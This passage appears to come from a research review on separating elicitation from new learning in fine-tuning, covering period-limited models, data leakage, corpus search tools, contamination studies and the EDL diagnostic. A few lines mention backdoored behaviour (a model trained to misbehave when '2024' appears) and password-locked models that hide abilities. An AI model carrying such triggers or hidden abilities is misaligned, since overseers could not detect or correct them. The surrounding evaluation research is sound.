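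*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the pretraining of the ChronoGPT models, which were built for finance research, where a model trained on later news can seem to predict share prices. The researchers trained the first model on 7 billion tokens of text from before 2000, going through them about three times. They then continued training on text from 2000 onwards, 65 billion tokens in total, and saved a model for every year up to 2024.

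Neighbouring models differ by one year of text, so in principle researchers can compare them to measure how much a model gains from training on text about a particular event. However, the later model has also trained for longer, and the sources of text change over time. Starting with the 2013 model, the researchers added web pages from Common Crawl, and the models became much better at predicting text in general. An improvement between the 2012 and 2013 models may therefore have nothing to do with the events of 2013.

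To keep later knowledge out of the chat versions, He and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to screen the fine-tuning examples. They kept about 425,000 that it classified with full confidence as requiring no knowledge from after 1999. They then gave the presidents test to all 26 models. The models got 67 of 83 predictions right for elections up to their cutoffs and none of 73 for later elections.

The errors about earlier elections make the second figure less reassuring. The models for 2010 to 2014 correctly named Barack Obama as the president who followed George W. Bush. All ten models from 2015 to 2024 answered "George W." instead, although each had trained on all of the 2014 model's training text. A wrong answer on this test is therefore weak evidence that the right answer was missing from the training text.

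Other groups have chosen much earlier cutoff dates. The table's figures for Ranke-4B come from *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026), a study of historical Polish models.

| Models | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | Every year from 1999 to 2024 | Roughly 1.8 billion | 7 billion tokens, plus 65 billion added by 2024 |
| Ranke-4B | Several, from 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
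| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| talkie | End of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |

A team of economic historians built Ranke-4B with several cutoffs, so researchers can compare a model whose training text ends before an event with one whose text ends after it. TypewriterLM, by Luo and colleagues, has one cutoff, just before the First World War. Its corpus begins in 1700 and consists almost entirely of books from Harvard's library. Training went through the corpus about 2.6 times.

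ChronoGPT's corpus is small by current standards because the researchers had to discard so much text, and the historical models share this large practical disadvantage. A Qwen model of similar size trained on about 31 times as many tokens, and an automatic judge preferred the 1999 ChronoGPT's answers to Qwen's only 12.6% of the time. When He and colleagues used the models to trade shares on the news, ChronoGPT achieved about 54% of the larger models' return relative to risk. They treat this as a lower bound on how much of the predictability is genuine, because the larger models' advantage could come from later events in their training data or from their greater ability.

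### talkie and its modern twin

talkie's modern twin helps to separate the effect of dates from the effect of ability. As talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base* page describes, the twin learned from the same number of tokens as talkie, but the text came from FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages.

On standard tests, talkie does worse than its twin on average, but the two are similar in basic language understanding and arithmetic. Many of the factual questions make no sense from the perspective of 1930, so talkie could not reasonably have answered them from its corpus. When the developers removed these questions, the gap in knowledge shrank by roughly half, according to *Introducing talkie*. The cutoff therefore seems to explain about half of that gap.

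The developers attribute the rest partly to differences in subject matter and partly to scanning errors, which arose when a computer converted the old pages into text. They trained some models on scanned text and others on human transcriptions of the same works. With the same computing power, the models trained on scanned text achieved only 30% of the performance of the others, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. A model may therefore fail to learn a fact that appears in a badly scanned book, so the two corpora differ in more than their dates.

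Modern wording can also make a historical model look less capable than it is. Luo and colleagues examined this with HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Removing questions on modern topics barely changed TypewriterLM's score. They then had Claude rewrite the remaining questions in an older style, changing "baking cookies" to "baking biscuits at the hearth", for example. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, talkie's hardly changed, and that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Fine-tuning TypewriterLM on modern English might likewise raise its score without teaching it anything about the task.

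The ranking of talkie and its twin reverses on questions about the past. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions about English-language texts from 1831 to 1930 and scored models by the probability they gave to the right answers. Talkie got 44.0% right on questions of knowledge and inference, and the twin got 34.1%. On filling gaps in period texts, talkie got 39.5% and the twin 18.2%. The twin's training data evidently lacked much of the text that talkie was trained on, so researchers can't treat the twin as a copy of talkie with modern knowledge added.

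The developers also tested whether historical models could write Python, a modern programming language. They gave historical and modern models a few example functions, followed by a short programming exercise, and allowed 100 attempts at each. The historical models did far worse than the modern ones, but improved slowly as training was scaled up.

The models' correct solutions were all either one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to one of the examples. In the most impressive case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places through the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding function by replacing a plus sign with a minus sign.

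The developers think this suggests that talkie understands inverse functions. They may be right, since ciphers of this kind are much older than computers and talkie could have read about them. But the solution differs by one character from text in the prompt, and a model that copies the example with small random changes has a fair chance of producing it in 100 attempts. Neither explanation requires talkie to have learned much about programming.

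### How later text enters the corpus

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several of his laws. It can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Its corpus must therefore contain some text from well after 1930.

The developers had used a classifier to look for phrases that did not belong to the period, but it missed some documents. A modern document may have the wrong date in its catalogue entry, and a modern edition of an old book may have a new introduction or footnotes. Newer systems that use language models to transcribe scans make fewer errors, but the developers found that they sometimes insert modern information into old text.

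TypewriterLM could generate a statement that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version could generate an explanation of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced these two of the model's leaks to likely sources, a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882 and the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789. The library's main date for a series can be the year the series began, so volumes from after 1913 passed the filter.

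Kocur searched the text of his Polish corpus, which covers 1800 to 1918, for later words and years rather than relying on catalogue dates. Many of the matches were false alarms. "Stalin" appeared as a surname in the press in 1914, a loan from 1908 ran until 1968, and a scanning error had turned the year 1289 into 1989. The search also missed some modern material that contained no suspicious words or years. Thirteen scans came from a lending collection that holds modern editions still in copyright, and their date fields had not shown that they were modern.

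Despite these checks, Kocur later found 90 documents that were certainly too recent, mostly modern translations of older works. They made up 0.04% of the corpus, and he puts the upper limit for later text from that source at 0.38%. In a corpus the size of talkie's, 0.04% would be about 100 million tokens, roughly the length of a thousand novels.

Later knowledge can also enter during fine-tuning. talkie's developers took its first fine-tuning examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold conversations with it. After this kind of training, a smaller version of talkie started answering in the numbered lists popular on modern websites.

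TypewriterLM's fine-tuning was stricter because every word of an example answer had to come from a historical passage, apart from common words such as "the". This kept the answers from stating later facts, although a modern model wrote some of the questions and helped select the examples.

### Measuring leaks in bits per byte

Researchers can look for leaks by measuring how well a model predicts descriptions of events from different years. If P is the probability the model gives to a description, then

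bits per byte = −log₂ P / (length of the description in bytes)

If a model assigns a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰ to a 100-byte description, encoding the description takes 1.2 bits per byte. This number is lower for text the model predicts better, so it should be higher for descriptions of events missing from the model's training data.

Luo and colleagues applied this to 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, covering 1700 to 2025. For each model, they divided the average loss on events after its cutoff by the average loss on events before it. TimeCapsuleLLM, included below, is a small model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875.

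| Model | Cutoff | Bits per byte before | Bits per byte after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |
| talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |

Llama is an ordinary modern model, but its ratio is almost the same as talkie's because Llama also has a cutoff, and the test compares events before and after 2023. Llama's figure is uncertain, since the benchmark contains only 38 later events, but one would expect a ratio well above 1 from any model at its own cutoff.

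Comparing the models on the same events is more informative. The historical models' prediction error begins to rise for events around their cutoffs, in the late nineteenth or early twentieth century. Llama's stays roughly level through those decades and falls slightly for more recent events. Descriptions of twentieth-century events are therefore not inherently harder to predict, so the rise in the historical models' error probably comes from their training text.

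Even a clear rise doesn't rule out leaks, because the ratio averages over hundreds of events. If 1% of the events after 1930 had leaked into talkie's corpus, and talkie predicted them as well as earlier events, its average for later events would fall by about 0.005 bits per byte and its ratio by only about 0.004. This is why talkie can have learned about Roosevelt's presidency and still have a ratio of 1.41. A low ratio doesn't prove a leak either. TimeCapsuleLLM has the lowest ratio in the table, probably because it is also bad at predicting events before its cutoff.

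Kocur ran a more controlled version of this test, putting period words and later words into matching sentences. For his largest model, loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on words from after 1918 than on period words, while two modern Polish models showed no such gap. The matching sentences reduce the influence of topic and style, but the test still measures an average and could miss a few leaked documents.

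Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. Under the stricter of their two standards, an answer had to give the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question. The looser standard required only the detail.

| Fine-tuned model | Events before the cutoff, strict | Events before the cutoff, loose | Events after the cutoff, strict | Events after the cutoff, loose |
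|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

TypewriterLM seems to leak slightly less than talkie by the looser standard, but it also recalls far fewer of the events it was supposed to learn about. If each model recalled leaked events as often as legitimate ones, the results would imply that about 1.7% of later events had leaked into talkie's corpus (0.9 / 53.3) and about 3% into TypewriterLM's (0.6 / 20.3). The difference depends on only a handful of answers, some of which may have been good guesses. Still, poor recall can make a model appear free of leaks even when its corpus contains them.

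The same test illustrates elicitation. Fine-tuning talkie into a chat model raised the share of pre-cutoff events for which it met the strict standard from 2.9% to 34.5%, while its score on later events stayed at 0.0%. Fine-tuning seems to have taught talkie how to answer questions using facts from pretraining. Some of the fine-tuning examples came from old encyclopedias and may have repeated a few of the events, but that overlap is unlikely to account for such a large increase.

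Even this result depends on the measure. Underwood and colleagues' test uses the probability of a given answer instead of the model's own reply. On that test, the same fine-tuning lowered talkie's score for knowledge and inference from 44.0% to 25.1%. Fine-tuning may have changed the style of talkie's answers enough to make the original wording less likely.

### Teaching software engineering to a model from 1930

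In the strongest test of new learning with talkie, described in *talkie-1930-coder*, a developer called ricdomolm fine-tuned the model on 100,000 step-by-step records of an AI agent working on software problems, far more than a few examples in a prompt. The benchmark was a 446-task version of SWE-bench Verified, which requires a model to fix real problems reported in software projects.

Over five runs, the fine-tuned talkie solved 23, 18, 20, 23 and 16 tasks, an average of 4.48%. In *talkie-web-coder*, ricdomolm reports that the web-trained twin, given the same fine-tuning, solved 31, 23 and 23 tasks in three runs, an average of 5.75%. The averages differ by fewer than six tasks, mostly because of the twin's first run, and its other two runs only equalled talkie's best. With so few runs and only one fine-tuned version of each model, the difference could easily be due to chance.

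talkie's score is good evidence of new learning. ricdomolm does not report how the model did before fine-tuning, but a model that could barely write one line of Python is very unlikely to have repaired modern software. Some text from the 1940s did leak into its corpus, and a little of it might even concern early computers, but that would hardly help with Python. The fine-tuning data must have supplied most of what talkie knows about programming, while its English and general reasoning came from old books.

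Teaching talkie this much took a lot of data. A related project, *mini-coder*, used 400,000 records based on the same collection of software problems, totaling about 5.5 billion tokens. If talkie's records were similar in length, they totaled about 1.4 billion tokens. That is 0.5% of its pretraining data, but several times more than O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models needed to relearn the subject filtered out of their pretraining data.

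The twin's result is harder to interpret. The web pages it was pretrained on included some code, so fine-tuning had more existing knowledge to bring out, but the twin gained little or no advantage. Pretraining may still matter a lot for programming. Both models solved so few tasks that a real difference in knowledge might not show up in the scores, and the twin was probably a poor programmer to begin with. ricdomolm's *mini-coder-1.7b* lists a score of 26.8% for a related model with 4 billion parameters, less than a third of the twin's size. That model started from Qwen 3 and had four times as many fine-tuning records, so either its pretraining or the additional records could explain the higher score.

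Prior knowledge should also help most when there is little fine-tuning data. The twin may have been well ahead after the first thousand records, with talkie catching up by 100,000. Testing both models at several points during fine-tuning would show whether the twin learned faster. Adding a second twin pretrained on plenty of code would show how much a model gains when it has more prior knowledge to elicit.

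## Searching released pretraining corpora for task knowledge

Researchers can avoid a new pretraining run by searching the published corpus of an existing model. They need a model released with its training data, not just weights that anyone can download and fine-tune. *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), contrasts open-weight models with fully open ones, which come with their training data and code. Ai2 is a nonprofit that builds fully open models.

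Few leading developers release their pretraining corpora. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) found that developers had not disclosed the training corpus of any of the top ten models on one leaderboard in October 2024.

The Pythia suite, from 2023, is the best-known set of fully open models for this kind of research. However, its largest model does no better than chance on the MMLU exam questions, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, so it has little exam knowledge to elicit. Olmicro, released on 30 November 2026, is meant as a modern replacement. It includes five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, their training data, and 1,707 training checkpoints. Even the smallest model scores well above chance on multiple-choice questions.

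For larger models, researchers can use Olmo 3, which has versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In *Olmo 3*, Ai2 announced it in November 2025 with "full traceability back to training data". The press release on Business Wire puts its corpus, Dolma 3, at 6 trillion tokens, while InfoQ (2025) gives 9.3 trillion. The smaller figure is probably the size of the selection used for pretraining, and the larger one the size of the collection it came from. It is better to search the selection, because a match in text that Ai2 left out would not show that the model was trained on it.

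### How an index finds a string

Reading trillions of tokens for every search would take far too long. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, avoid this by sorting the corpus in advance. Their search engine uses a suffix array, which lists every position in a text in the alphabetical order of what follows. For the six-letter text "aabaca", the list looks like this:

| Rank | Text from this position to the end | Starting position |
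|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 6 |
| 2 | aabaca | 1 |
| 3 | abaca | 2 |
| 4 | aca | 4 |
| 5 | baca | 3 |
| 6 | ca | 5 |

The index stores only the original text and the last column. All occurrences of a given string are next to each other in the list, so the engine only has to find the first and the last. For "a", these are at ranks 1 and 4, so the letter occurs four times.

To find the first match, the engine compares the string with the middle entry in the alphabetical list and discards the half that can't contain the first match. It repeats this until one position is left. For 5 trillion tokens, this takes about 43 steps, because log₂(5 × 10¹²) ≈ 42.2. Infini-gram splits very large corpora into parts and searches them in parallel.

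Counting a string takes about 20 milliseconds on average, even if the string is 1,000 tokens long. The engine can also retrieve the documents that contain the string and search for documents that contain several phrases at once. The main drawback is the index's size, which is 7 bytes per token, or 35 terabytes for 5 trillion tokens.

### From an answer back to the training text

OLMoTrace works in the other direction, starting from a model's answer and looking for its wording in the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it on infini-gram. For one of the models it supports, it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, in five steps:

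1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, without crossing the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To rank them, it multiplies together how common each token is, so long stretches with rare words come first.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and combines excerpts from the same document.
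5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the whole conversation.

The first step is fast because the list is sorted. For each token in the answer, OLMoTrace searches for all the text from that token to the end of the answer. The corpus almost certainly doesn't contain that whole text, but the search ends where it would have been, next to the text that shares the longest opening with it. One search per token is therefore enough to find the longest match. The first three steps take about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

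OLMoTrace searches fine-tuning data as well as pretraining data, which helps distinguish elicitation from new learning. In one example, the model correctly solved a competition mathematics problem that required calculating the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which is 210. OLMoTrace found that step of the model's solution word for word in the fine-tuning data. The model may have learned the step during fine-tuning, but the pretraining data could also contain the same calculation in a different notation.

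Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the model's answer. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found an example when he asked Olmo 3 about himself. The model generated the false claim that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere. OLMoTrace matched phrases in the answer to documents that had nothing to do with him.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports a similar problem with moral questions in several languages. Of the tokens that matched the training data, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% were in its decision. Decisions are short, so they would contain few matching tokens in any case, but matches elsewhere reveal little about where a judgment came from.

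### One fact in several forms

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a corpus contains the fact that the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, opened in 1962. Imagine that the corpus has five relevant documents, each with one of these sentences:

- "The Space Needle opened in 1962."
- "Seattle's best-known tower, the Space Needle, welcomed its first visitors in 1962."
- "La Space Needle a ouvert en 1962."
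- "The Space Needle opened on the first day of the Century 21 Exposition."
- "The Century 21 Exposition began in April 1962."

Neither of the last two gives the answer alone, but together they imply it. The researcher tries four searches. The first two are for the exact English and French sentences, and the third is for documents that contain both "Space Needle" and "1962". In the fourth, the researcher searches for "Space Needle opened", notices the exposition in the results, and then searches for its name together with "1962".

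| Form of the fact | Exact English | Exact French | Both terms | Two searches in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sentence | Found | Missed | Found | Found |
| Paraphrase | Missed | Missed | Found | Missed |
| Translation | Missed | Found | Found | Missed |
| Two sentences that imply it | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found |

Searching for both terms works best here, but in a real corpus it would also return many irrelevant pages, such as a travel guide that mentions the Space Needle and a hotel from 1962. It finds the French sentence only because the name and date are the same in French. It would miss a Japanese page that spelled the name in Japanese characters. The last search works only if the researcher notices the connection, and a longer chain of reasoning would be much harder to follow.

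Small changes in wording matter in practice too. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could find the source of code after its variables were renamed. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name breaks the match, and the short pieces between new names occur in many unrelated programs.

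Researchers can also search by meaning. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) describes a method that looks for similar passages and then uses a strong language model to compare them with the test question. This method can find paraphrases but is expensive.

### An early search for leaked test questions

In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned T5, a Google model, on many tasks written as instructions, then tested the new model, T0, on kinds of tasks they had left out. The results would be weaker evidence of generalization if T5 had already seen the test questions in C4, its pretraining corpus of web pages, so they used a suffix array to search C4 for those questions.

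They cut the test examples into pieces of 16 tokens and searched C4 for each piece. A shared passage of 32 tokens should contain at least one complete piece, so this catches long overlaps and some shorter ones. They then inspected the matches by hand.

| Test | Part of the example | Examples with a match |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Premise | 33.7% |
| ANLI | Hypothesis | 0.6% |
| RTE | Premise | 11.0% |
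| RTE | Hypothesis | 5.2% |
| HellaSwag | Whole example | 9.1% |
| Winogrande | Whole example | 0% |

ANLI and RTE test whether a model can tell if a sentence (the hypothesis) follows from a given text (the premise). Many premises come from the web, so some are expected to appear in a pretraining corpus, but seeing a premise doesn't reveal the answer if the hypothesis is new. The RTE hypotheses found in the corpus were mostly short facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", and knowing these facts might help a model. Webson and colleagues were more concerned about HellaSwag, because the web page that supplied the beginning of a scene also contains the right ending.

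The HellaSwag scores suggest that T5 made little use of these pages. Each question has four options, so T5 would have scored about 32% (9.1 + 0.25 × 90.9) if it had answered every matching question correctly and guessed the rest. Before the new training, it averaged 27.0%. T5 may still have stored some of the endings but been unable to follow the instructions.

### Exposure without usable knowledge

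A short match is weak evidence even of exposure, because text that the model wasn't trained on normally contains short matches too. Liu and colleagues tested infini-gram on new documents after removing overlapping documents from the 360-billion-token corpus. At a typical point in a new document, the previous six tokens already appeared in the same order somewhere in the corpus.

A longer match can prove that the model was trained on a test question and its answer, but not that it can use them. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, studied this by planting test questions in a corpus. They pretrained BERT models on Wikipedia together with labelled examples, such as film reviews followed by a rating from one to five. The corpus included the training examples and half of the test examples. They then fine-tuned the models on the training examples and compared the two halves of the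 test. They used two measures:

mem = accuracy on seen examples − accuracy on unseen examples, before fine-tuning

expl = accuracy on seen examples − accuracy on unseen examples, after fine-tuning

The first measures memorization by having the model fill in a review's hidden rating, as it did in pretraining. The second measures exploitation, which is how much that earlier exposure helps the model perform the task after fine-tuning.

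With 60 million tokens of Wikipedia and 200 copies of each planted review, memorization reached 60 percentage points and exploitation almost 40. With 600 million tokens and 100 copies, memorization was 15 points and exploitation less than 1. The model could still fill in some of the ratings, but this hardly helped it with the task.

The timing of the exposure also mattered, although a search finds the same documents regardless of when the model saw them. When the planted reviews came in the first third of pretraining, exploitation was as high as 17 points and exceeded memorization. When they came in the last third, exploitation disappeared, although memorization remained fairly high. This is partly because training changes the model less towards the end.

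These models were small even for 2022, and BERT learns less from each copy than current models do. Its training hides only 15% of tokens at a time, so it predicts a particular rating in about 15 of every 100 copies, whereas a left-to-right model predicts it in every copy. As Magar and Schwartz added more Wikipedia text, exploitation rose in the larger of the two BERT models but fell in the smaller one. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current models, but the distinction between memorization and exploitation still applies, and it resembles the one between stored and extractable facts in the biography experiments.

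Even if a model improves after seeing test examples, similar text might have helped it just as much. Palavalli and colleagues further pretrained GPT-2 Large on test examples, either unchanged or altered in various ways, and then fine-tuned it on separate training examples. For comparison, they trained other copies the same way, but with similar examples that were not in the test. The two groups usually summarized texts about equally well.

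They call the benefit of such similar examples "prior task understanding" and do not count it as contamination. This makes sense for judging whether a test is fair. But similar examples and copies of the test questions both count as earlier training when deciding whether fine-tuning elicited or taught a skill, and a search for the test questions misses the similar examples.

### Ability without a match

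A model may do well on a test because it is good at the task or because the test questions were in its corpus. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, separated these two possibilities to explain earlier results in reinforcement learning. Other researchers had found that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random. One explanation was that Qwen had memorized the test questions.

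Wu and colleagues checked for memorization by giving models the first part of a question and having them complete it. Given 60% of a question, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 21% of the questions in one mathematics test and 34% in another. Neither it nor a Llama model could do this for any question in Operation, a test in which models apply newly defined arithmetic operations. Yet both models were already good at Operation when given several attempts.

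Random rewards worked on Operation too:

| Test and model | Before training | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation, Qwen | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Operation, Llama | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| Puzzle, Qwen | 0.8% | 1.2% | 16.8% |
| Puzzle, Llama | 2.0% | 0.8% | 15.6% |

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the gains on Operation probably came from abilities the models already had. On Puzzle, where both models started close to zero, only correct rewards helped. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model's initial ability at the task explains the results better than contamination does.

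This also shows the limits of searching. A search for the Operation questions would presumably find nothing, because each one defines a new rule. But a large corpus contains a huge number of ordinary algebra lessons that also ask students to substitute numbers into a formula, and no particular string identifies that skill.

The experiment's weak point is its test for memorization. Wu and colleagues could not search the corpora of Qwen and Llama, which are secret, and a model can fail to complete a question it has seen. Fu and colleagues, who reviewed 50 papers on detecting contamination, note that models usually memorize text word for word only after repeated exposure. They also found that some detection methods based on the model's own probabilities do about as well as random guessing. Researchers who repeated the experiment with Olmo 3 could also search its corpus.

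### Counting documents

A search can also measure how often a fact or term appears. According to Magar and Schwartz, Razeghi and colleagues found in 2022 that models were consistently more accurate on arithmetic problems whose terms were more common in the pretraining data. This is only a correlation, and problems with common numbers may also be easier because those numbers tend to be small and round.

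Magar and Schwartz's experiment is better evidence that frequency matters, because they chose the number of copies. Both memorization and exploitation rose as they added copies. But their copies were identical. In the biography experiments, varying the text made facts extractable when repeating it did not. Researchers who count documents should therefore count different wordings separately from duplicates.

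### Grades of evidence

Researchers can get closer to causal evidence by estimating how much each document influenced the model's answers. Doing this for a whole corpus takes a lot of computation, so Riedl (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, used a sample of the training data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Estimates for single documents were too noisy, but averages over 576 combinations of topic and format showed that social and scientific reasoning relied on different parts of the corpus.

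Riedl then applied unlearning to topics that seemed influential, such as literature for questions about social situations. This lowered the relevant score more than unlearning randomly chosen text from the same topics did. This result is partial evidence that the text contributed to the ability, although unlearning can also damage or hide abilities that came from elsewhere.

The possible results of a search differ greatly in strength:

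| Result | What it supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A few words match | Almost nothing | Whether the document is even about the subject |
| A document states the fact | The model was exposed to it | Whether the model stored it |
| Many documents state it in different ways | The model probably stored it and can extract it | Whether the model can use it for the task |
| Unlearning influential text lowers the score | The text probably contributed | Whether unlearning did other damage |
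| No exact match | The corpus lacks that wording | Whether it contains a paraphrase or translation |
| No match after varied searches | The corpus probably doesn't state the fact | Whether the model could infer it or has the general skill |

Checkpoints could make the second result more informative. If researchers can work out when a document appeared in training, they can test the model shortly before and after. Suppose one checkpoint of Olmicro can't complete a sentence about a fact, but the next one, 1,000 steps later, can. If the only documents that state the fact appeared between the two, the model very likely learned it from them. Fine-tuning both checkpoints on questions about other facts would then show whether the model can also extract this one.

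## How well elicitation diagnostics recover the known answer

A tester who doesn't know what a model's corpus contained has to rely on an elicitation diagnostic, a measurement meant to show whether a fine-tuning gain came from elicitation or new learning. Trying a diagnostic on cases where the answer is known shows how reliable it is.

### Scoring a diagnostic

Suppose researchers plant the knowledge relevant to 40 tasks in a pretraining corpus and keep out the knowledge relevant to another 40. They pretrain models on this corpus, then fine-tune them on all 80 tasks. The models improve on every task, and a diagnostic classifies each gain without using the corpus. These numbers are invented.

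| Knowledge in the corpus | Classified as elicited | Classified as new learning |
|---|---|---|
| Planted (40 tasks) | 36 | 4 |
| Absent (40 tasks) | 10 | 30 |

The diagnostic correctly classifies 36 of the 40 elicited gains (90% sensitivity) and 30 of the 40 newly learned ones (75% specificity).

A tester also needs to know how often an "elicited" verdict is right. Here 36 of 46 are right, or 78%, but the rate is that high only because half the tasks were planted. If 20% of real gains are elicitation, the diagnostic correctly identifies 18 of the 20 elicited gains in every 100. It also misclassifies 20 of the 80 newly learned gains as elicited, so only 18 of its 38 "elicited" verdicts are right, or 47%. Of its 62 "new learning" verdicts, 60 are right, so the diagnostic might still suit a developer whose main worry is overlooking a dangerous ability that the model already has.

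Eighty tasks is also a small sample. With 30 correct verdicts out of 40, the true specificity could plausibly be from 60% to 86%. The share of "elicited" verdicts that are correct in the last example would then range from 36% to 62%.

With the password-locked models from Greenblatt and colleagues and the circuit-broken models from Hofstätter and colleagues, researchers can measure only a diagnostic's sensitivity, so they also need filtered models to measure its specificity. If the diagnostic gives a number instead of a yes-or-no answer, researchers should choose the cut-off on one set of tasks and test it on another.

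### Counting the bits a model absorbs

Excess description length (EDL) is the most fully worked-out diagnostic of this kind. It uses the model's loss on each example, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gives to the right answer. A loss of 2 bits means a probability of 25%, and a loss of 0.2 bits means about 87%. The definition is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L_test

where ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th fine-tuning example just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the final model's average loss on fresh examples. The sum covers only the first pass through the data, even if training continues for several more.

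Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them one at a time, using the model's predictions to shorten each message, and both train their copies on each answer before she sends the next. The higher the probability the model assigns to an answer, the fewer bits Alice needs to send it. The sum of the losses is the total length of her messages. Subtracting n · L_test removes the part that even the final model could not have predicted, which leaves the information that helps with new questions.

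Consider two models that each train on 100 examples, start with a loss of 2 bits and finish with a loss of 0.2. The first model's loss stays at 2 bits for three examples and then drops straight to 0.2:

EDL = (3 × 2 + 97 × 0.2) − 100 × 0.2 = 5.4 bits

The second model's loss falls steadily, so it averages about 1.1 bits over the 100 examples:

EDL ≈ 100 × 1.1 − 100 × 0.2 = 90 bits

Comparing only the losses before and after training would not distinguish the two models, yet the second absorbed almost 17 times as much information. On Donoway and colleagues' account, the first case looks like elicitation and the second like new learning.

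### More data, more evidence

A low EDL is not enough to identify elicitation, because a model that has learned almost nothing also has a low EDL. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of teaching. A task has K separate concepts, each example covers one of them at random, and the learner masters a concept the first time it comes up, which lowers the loss on that concept by Δ bits. The expected EDL per example is then

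EDL/n ≈ (KΔ/n) · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)]

The table shows the results of this formula for a task with 50 concepts and Δ = 1.8 bits. For comparison, it includes the model whose loss dropped after three examples.

| Fine-tuning examples | Sudden drop: total EDL | Sudden drop: EDL per example | 50 concepts: total EDL | 50 concepts: EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.4 | 1.08 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
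| 50 | 5.4 | 0.11 | 23.8 | 0.48 |
| 90 | 5.4 | 0.06 | 48.3 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 5.4 | 0.01 | 90.0 | 0.18 |

With five examples, the model learning from scratch has the lower total because it still can't answer most new questions. The figures per example are more useful than the totals, since they fall throughout the table for the sudden drop but rise for the 50 concepts until there are about 1.8 examples per concept. Donoway and colleagues propose using this initial rise to identify teaching.

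However, the curve a tester sees depends on the smallest dataset they try. One or two examples don't help the first model at all, so its EDL is zero, but at three examples it jumps to 1.8 bits per example. A tester who tried datasets of one, two and three examples would see a rise for this model too. The two curves have the same general shape but peak at different dataset sizes, so a tester still needs known cases to decide how early a peak must come to count as elicitation.

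### Misleading values

Learning the answer format can hide the difference between the two cases. Suppose every answer had to begin with a set phrase that added 20 bits on each of the first two examples, after which the model had learned it. Both totals would rise by 40 bits, from 5.4 and 90 to 45.4 and 130. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

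EDL also depends on the training settings. If a lower learning rate made the first model need 30 examples instead of three, its EDL would be 54 bits, even though its prior knowledge was the same. EDL values are therefore comparable only when the training method is the same. They also vary with the choice and order of the examples, so it is worth averaging several runs. The theory so far covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it can't settle the disputes about reinforcement learning.

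A new ability that few questions require can also produce a low EDL. If a rule saves 2 bits on 5% of the test questions, learning it lowers the average loss by only 0.1 bits.

Simple skills are probably a more serious problem. EDL measures how much a model still had to learn, which may be little because the model already knew a lot or because the task is easy. For example, a model might learn Redwood Research's rule of misbehaving whenever "2024" appears in the prompt after three examples and absorb 5.4 bits, the same as in the elicited case above.

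Comparing the model under test with an otherwise identical model, pretrained on data with the knowledge filtered out, would help explain a low score. If the filtered model absorbed 90 bits from the same examples and the model under test absorbed 5.4, prior knowledge would be the likely reason. If both absorbed 5.4 bits, the task would be easy to learn even without that knowledge.

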